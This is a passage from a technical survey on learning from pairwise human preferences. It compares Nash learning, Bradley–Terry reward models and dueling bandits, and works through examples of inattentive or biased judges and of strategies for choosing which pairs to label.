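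Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied Nash learning to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, using human choices between pairs of images. They report consistently better results than existing preference-based methods. This doesn't establish that handling cycles caused the improvement. Their method learns from images the current model has just produced, while Diffusion-DPO, the image version of direct preference optimisation, learns from a fixed dataset. Fresh comparisons could help even if people's preferences were consistent. The training loss is also logistic, like the Bradley–Terry loss, so each round in effect fits one score per image to comparisons among the current model's outputs. The scores can change from round to round, so the method can still respond to a cycle.

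Theory suggests that the choice of method matters little if cycles are weak. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) measures how far a table of pairwise preferences is from one that single scores could produce. When this distance is small, the first round of a simple Nash algorithm nearly matches RLHF in which each answer's reward is its average advantage over the starting policy's answers. The second round makes most of the correction for cycles. A developer who can't run many rounds may therefore get most of the benefit from two.

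Nash learning and RLHF can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because Nash learning compares policies by win rate and RLHF compares them by average score. Suppose one policy always gives an answer worth 1, while another gives an answer worth 5 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 1.5, but wins only 48% of comparisons with the first. Anyone who trusts the scores should prefer the second policy. Koriyama and Liang also describe Nash learning as more pessimistic than reward-based training, since it optimizes against the most damaging opponent, and question whether this is the right aim for a generative model.

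### When the majority is wrong

Nash learning drops the assumption that preferences are consistent, but it does nothing to correct a mistaken majority. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, that answer is the Condorcet winner, and without a penalty Nash learning would always give it. With the penalty at λ = 10, Nash learning raises the share of answers that agree with the false belief from 50% to 73%, compared with 98% for the reward model in the earlier example. The increase is smaller only because a 60% win rate is 0.1 above 50%, while the same majority gives a reward gap of 0.405, so the same λ has less effect. At λ = 40, Nash learning also reaches 98%.

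Assuming a consistent ranking can correct an isolated mistake. Suppose A is truly best, B second and C worst, and annotators prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time each. But they prefer C to A 55% of the time because C has an impressive opening. If each pair is compared equally often, a reward model still ranks the three correctly, because A's clear win over B and C's clear loss to B outweigh the narrow mistake. Nash learning uses all three majorities without correction. The von Neumann winner gives A and C 44% of the time each and B 11%, so the worst answer appears as often as the best.

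One argument for Nash learning is that it doesn't impose a ranking that the comparisons don't support. In Xing's example of inattentive judges, the majority was correct on every pair, but the fitted scores put the wrong option first, whereas the von Neumann winner was the best option.

A reward model can also turn a trivial difference into a clear favourite. If 34% of annotators share Ana's ranking, 33% Ben's and 33% Chloe's, summary A gets a slightly higher score than the others, and training without a penalty would produce only A. If Ben's group had the 34% instead, it would produce only B. In both cases, the von Neumann winner gives each summary between 32% and 34% of the time. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning represents a divided population better. But the contrast is much smaller with the usual penalty. At λ = 10 and equal starting probabilities,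 training on the reward model raises A's probability only to about 38%.

A cycle can come from disagreement or from error, and the comparisons alone aren't enough to tell which. If three readers want different kinds of summary, giving each kind a third of the time is a fair compromise. But when a cycle involves three answers about a safe dose of a medicine, some annotators were probably wrong, and giving each answer a third of the time would be dangerous.

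## Reward models and dueling bandits given the same imperfect judge

Many dueling bandit algorithms fit scores, as reward models do, rather than working only with wins and losses. Di and colleagues' algorithm estimates utilities from choices by maximum likelihood, and with a logistic link function the result is a Bradley–Terry reward model. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole of RLHF as one bandit problem, in which the prompt is the context, the answers are the options, and the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features.

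The problem can be divided by who picks the pairs to compare. In passive training, the learner receives a fixed set of labels. In active training, the learner picks the prompts and pairs itself. In deployment, it picks answers for real users and learns from their choices.

The setting also determines what counts as success. Rating two bad answers harms no one, so in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) judge a learner only by how far its final choice falls short of the best answer, not by its total regret.

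In theory the two measures are closely related. Li and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the policy from active training falls short by at most order d/√(κT) after T comparisons, where κ is the lowest slope of the link function. Total regret in deployment is at most of order d√(T/κ), which is T times the first bound. Passive training has no such rate because its bound depends on how well the fixed labels cover the features of the best answers, so the learner may gain little from even a million comparisons of the wrong pairs.

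The learners also differ in the errors they allow for, as a table below shows.

### Four learners and one inattentive judge

Xing's inattentive judge, from the section on reward models, is a good test for both methods. The true values are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. At ε = 0.4, the judge picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. The table shows the results for four learners if each pair is compared equally often.

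| Learner | Quantity | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Fitted score | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | B |
| Borda | Average share of wins | 60% | 64% | 26% | B |
| Condorcet | Majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Von Neumann | Probability in the lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |

The first two learners agree because Bradley–Terry scores always rank options by their Borda counts when all pairs are equally common. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a 2024 proof of this by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The result follows from the match between predicted and actual wins mentioned in the previous section. If B's score is higher than A's, the model predicts that B does better than A against every other option and wins their direct duel more than half the time. B's predicted total of wins is therefore higher than A's, and so is its actual total.

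*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) concludes that RLHF without a KL penalty picks the Borda winner. A bandit that looks for the Borda winner, such as Tang and colleagues' algorithm, would make the same mistake here, even though it fits no scores. The mistake comes from letting results against C influence the choice between A and B.

According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), RLHF and Nash learning both settle on the Condorcet winner if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. RLHF can miss this winner when the choices don't follow that model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that rewards built as weighted sums of features can also contradict majorities, even with equal numbers of comparisons.

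The mistake comes from the training loss rather than from using single scores, since scores of 2, 1 and 0 would agree with all three majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats reward-model training as a voting rule that picks the scores with the lowest total loss, where the Bradley–Terry loss is one of many possible losses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss makes the scores agree with majorities.

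Following majorities can be slow. A simple vote needs about 70 comparisons of A with B to put A ahead with 95% probability when ε = 0.4, and about 6,800 when ε = 0.04. With too few comparisons, a learner that follows the majority can still pick B by chance.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The fitted lead of A over B is a compromise between direct and indirect evidence. The direct comparison puts A ahead by ε. The route through C puts B ahead by 4ε, because B beats C by 5ε and A beats C by only ε. With equally common pairs, this route has half the weight of the direct comparison, since it combines the random variation of two comparisons. If a developer asks about A and B *w* times as often as about each other pair, A's fitted lead for small ε is

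[w × ε + 0.5 × (−4ε)] / (w + 0.5) = ε(w − 2)/(w + 0.5)

The lead changes sign at w = 2, the threshold mentioned earlier. The approximation is rough at ε = 0.4, where the ranking from the exact fit reverses at w = 1.43.

| *w* | A's lead, approximate | A's lead, exact | Predicted share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 17% |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.12 | 47% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 52% |
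| 5 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 58% |

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version that doesn't require small log-odds. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the observed ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears, so errors fall mainly on rare pairs.

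A dueling bandit that fits Bradley–Terry scores would soon give C a low score and, to avoid poor options, spend most of its comparisons on A and B. These direct comparisons would lead it to correctly rank A first, although it uses the same model and judge as the reward model that ranked B first. Nothing in the algorithm corrects for the judge's inattention.

Other ways of choosing pairs make the mistake worse. A learner that picks the pair with the largest predicted difference would mostly compare B with C. If it compares them five times as often as each of the other pairs, B's lead over A grows from 0.12 to 0.37.

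### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the judge also likes long answers, and B is longer, so B now beats A 60% of the time while the other percentages stay the same. B beats both A and C more than half the time and has the highest average and the highest score, so all four learners choose it. Comparing A and B more often doesn't help, because the direct comparison puts B ahead by 0.4 and the indirect comparison through C puts it ahead by 1.6, so any compromise between them favours B. A bandit that settles on B has linear regret, as with the wine judge.

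Indirect evidence can correct a wrong majority, as in the previous section, but this too depends on which pairs the learner asks about. Suppose the judge prefers B to A 55% of the time, but prefers A to C 88% of the time and B to C only 60% of the time. If all pairs are asked about equally often, the Bradley–Terry and Borda learners correctly choose A, while the other two choose B. But if A and B are compared more than about 2.8 times as often as each other pair, the Bradley–Terry learner also chooses B.

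Concentrating on the leading pair therefore makes a reward model behave more like a learner that follows majorities. This helps when attention is uneven but the direct majority is right, and hurts when a bias has reversed that majority. The labels alone don't show which situation applies.

A majority can also mislead when the judge makes no mistakes. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example from robotics in which one control policy succeeds completely 70% of the time and fails otherwise. It beats a policy with an average score of 0.85 in about 70% of comparisons, since a complete success beats a good attempt. Bradley–Terry ranks the unreliable policy first, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that ranking. A Condorcet learner would choose the same policy. The comparisons measure how often one policy's attempt beats the other's, while the goal is a high average score.

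### Errors that each learner can survive

The next table extends the comparison to other errors. Its last column covers bandits designed for flips or fading misperception, such as Di and colleagues' algorithm and RoSMID.

| Error | Reward model on fixed pairs | Learner that follows majorities | Bandit designed for limited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at one rate below 50% | Right order if pairs are equally common | Right, but slower | Right, but slower |
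| Uneven attention without defaults | May rank a worse option first | Right, but slow on hidden differences | No useful guarantee |
| A lasting bias that reverses the top pair | Wrong unless other pairs correct it | Wrong | Linear regret |
| A limited number of flips, placed anywhere | Vulnerable on rare pairs | Vulnerable on rare pairs | Sublinear regret if flips become rare |
| Misperception that fades | Early errors matter less as labels accumulate | Right eventually | Sublinear regret for ρ below 1 |
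| Cyclic preferences | Ranking depends on the pairs asked | No Condorcet winner, but a von Neumann lottery exists | No guarantee, since no utilities fit |

The entry for uneven attention in the last column comes from treating inattention as flipped answers. An attentive judge with β = 1 would pick A over B 73% of the time, while the inattentive one does so 60% of the time. To account for this gap, we have to count about 13% of all comparisons of A with B as flipped, however long learning continues. The corruption budget then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the regret bound becomes useless. The bandit may still settle on A in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

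### Turning comparisons into rewards

Some theorems connect the two kinds of learning directly. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on comparisons. Their interface sits between the algorithm and the people:

1. The algorithm tries a behaviour and requests its reward.
2. The interface keeps every reward function that still fits the earlier answers. If these functions nearly agree on how much better the behaviour is than a fixed reference behaviour, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
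3. If they disagree, people compare the behaviour with the reference several times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, so that 73% becomes 1 on the logistic curve, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more trials than it would with the true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function may be and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on the number of trials.

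The conversion requires a known link function whose slope never gets too close to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can otherwise be impossible to identify. Suppose people prefer a good outcome to a safe one 73% of the time, and the safe one to a bad one 88% of the time. With a logistic link function, the differences in reward are 1 and 2, so a lottery with a 70% chance of the good outcome and a 30% chance of the bad one is worth 0.1 more than the safe outcome. With another link function, the differences might be 1 and 3, and the lottery would be worth 0.2 less than the safe outcome.

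The interface has a further weakness with the inattentive judge, because the option that looks best depends on the reference. The interface gets its reference by running a random policy before any person has answered a question, so the reference could be any of the three options. If it is C, A appears better than C by 0.4 and B by 2, so B looks best. If it is A or B, A looks best.

Changing the reference during learning would avoid this problem. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, propose a bandit that compares regions of options with a common reference, then takes its next reference from the region that did best. In a three-option version, a learner that starts with C as its reference would pick B, compare the others with B, and find that A wins. The paper's guarantee assumes a single utility function, so it doesn't cover the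 inattentive judge.

When no reward function fits the preferences, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game that existing reinforcement-learning methods can solve.

### Why "twice the regret" is easy to misread

Sharma and colleagues also prove an exact relation between comparisons and scores, for a linear link function. Each option *x* has an average reward μ(x) between 0 and 1, and

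P(x beats y) = ½ × (1 + μ(x) − μ(y))

A learner that receives rewards can imitate a duel. It tries each option once, gets a reward of 1 or 0 from each, and declares the option with the higher reward the winner, tossing a coin if they tie. If the average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the better option wins outright 40% of the time. The two tie 50% of the time, and the better option wins half of those ties, so it wins 65% of duels, which matches the formula. Any dueling algorithm can therefore run for T rounds using 2T ordinary rewards, and the total reward lost is exactly twice the dueling regret.

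The factor of two comes from how the theorem measures regret, and doesn't mean that comparisons are twice as hard to learn from as scores. If two options differ in reward by 0.2, the better one wins a duel with probability 0.6, only 0.1 above even, so the same pair has half as much regret when measured in duels. The theorem carries lower bounds on regret over from scores to comparisons, so comparisons can't make this problem fundamentally easier. They don't make it fundamentally harder either, because the algorithm's upper bound matches the best known rate for scores, apart from logarithmic factors.

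A learner may also have both kinds of feedback. In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) study a bandit problem in which the learner observes one reward and one duel per round. They show that the learner can learn to reject each inferior option through whichever source incurs less regret. Suppose A leads B by 0.3 in rewards and by 0.1 in duels. With equal weight on both kinds of regret, rejecting B through rewards incurs about a third as much regret as rejecting it through duels. They assume only that options with higher average rewards win more than half of their duels against worse ones. The inattentive judge satisfies this condition, so their guarantee would hold if the learner could also observe unbiased rewards. A judge who favours B because of its length would violate the condition.

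### Guarantees and practical evidence

Most of these bandit guarantees have been tested only on simulated judges. Sharma and colleagues ran their algorithm for 100 million comparisons per trial, on options with two settings and a utility function they wrote themselves. A hundred million comparisons would be about 3,000 for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. The experiment confirms that the algorithm approaches the best option, but no annotation project could afford that many comparisons.

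By contrast, developers have used reward models in products with very large numbers of users, so these models can clearly improve a language model. But their main guarantee, that the fit converges to the true choice probabilities, applies only when those probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues add that learning is faster when the differences between options are large and the compared pairs connect all the options well. None of this limits the damage from a bias that annotators share.

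Practical success also doesn't show that the theory's assumptions hold. A reward model can improve answers overall while ranking some dangerous ones too high, and an average win rate could hide this.

### Planning comparisons before labelling

A learner can choose pairs well without making the annotator wait after each comparison. Scheid and colleagues choose all pairs in advance, using only the answers' features, so that the comparisons measure every relevant direction in feature space. They then fit the reward model once. Comparing two excellent answers teaches the learner little if their features are nearly the same.

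In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) apply a similar idea to direct preference optimisation. Because labelling answers costs more than generating them, they generate many answers per prompt and label only the most informative pairs. They tie their measure of information to the quality of the final policy and prove matching upper and lower bounds. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, their method needed fewer labels than common alternatives.

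Both methods assume Bradley–Terry choices, so they too can spend labels on differences that judges can't see.

### Online RLHF with chosen pairs

Online methods keep collecting labels as the policy improves. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding pairs whose uncertainty matters for improving the policy. Labeling an uncertain comparison between two answers the policy would never give does little to improve it.

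In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested such a method at Google DeepMind on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the judge's choice for every possible pair, and the algorithm sent the judge the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about a text's sentiment, it chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". It updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 of the judge's choices.

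With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data. Their judge was a larger reward model trained on human feedback, which chose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They used the same judge to measure the final win rates. The experiment is strong evidence that choosing which pairs to compare saves labels when all the judge's errors are random, but it can't show what happens when the judge is inattentive or has a different bias from that of the people it is meant to serve.

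Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several ways of choosing pairs of answers, using 30 open-weight models to write the answers and an AI to judge them. They trained one model directly on the resulting preferences and fitted a separate reward model to the same preferences. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in percentage points.

| How the method chooses a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
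|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DTS, a standard dueling-bandit method for keeping regret low, did worse than choosing pairs at random. It found good answers, but comparing two good answers gave a weak training signal. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The ranking of these selection methods depends partly on the training method, since random pairs and DTS did much better with two alternatives to direct preference optimisation, though only with large datasets.

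With the inattentive judge, the advantage would probably reverse. DTS would concentrate on A and B and identify A as better, while DeltaUCB would mostly compare B with C. Melikidze and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem because their judge marked each answer separately on four qualities and preferred the one with the higher average. An answer's marks therefore never depended on which answer it was compared with.

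They also report results for a method that needs no judge because it always treats a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's. Fine-tuning on these pairs gained 13.7 points, but the reward model gained only 10.0. Pukdee and colleagues' theory suggests one reason. If the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, the ideal Bradley–Terry score measures how much more likely the first source is than the second to write a given answer. The reward model may have learned to recognise a large Qwen model's writing, which is a poor guide to the quality of other models' answers.

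*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses which prompts to send to the judge. For each prompt, an ensemble of reward models votes for the best of 20 answers. If the votes are widely split, the algorithm queries the judge. Otherwise it uses the ensemble's prediction as the label. It trains the policy on these predicted labels but never the ensemble, which could otherwise reinforce its own mistakes. In tests on two small language models, again with a reward model as the judge, the method achieved higher win rates than three alternatives over 30,000 queries, though its lead over the strongest was small.

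Requesting human labels only where the models in an ensemble disagree saves labels on questions they already get right, but it also misses the errors they share. If all the models learned from judges who miss a dangerous drug interaction, they may rank the same wrong answer highest, and the prompt will never reach a person.

Singhal and colleagues also discard close pairs, those for which the ensemble predicts a preference between roughly 29% and 71%, because they regard such comparisons as inherently ambiguous. This makes sense when two answers are nearly identical. In the three-option example, however, the ensemble's prediction would have to pass through that range before A could overtake B, and while it is in that range the filter discards the only comparison that favours A. A developer could instead send a sample of the close pairs to a more careful judge.
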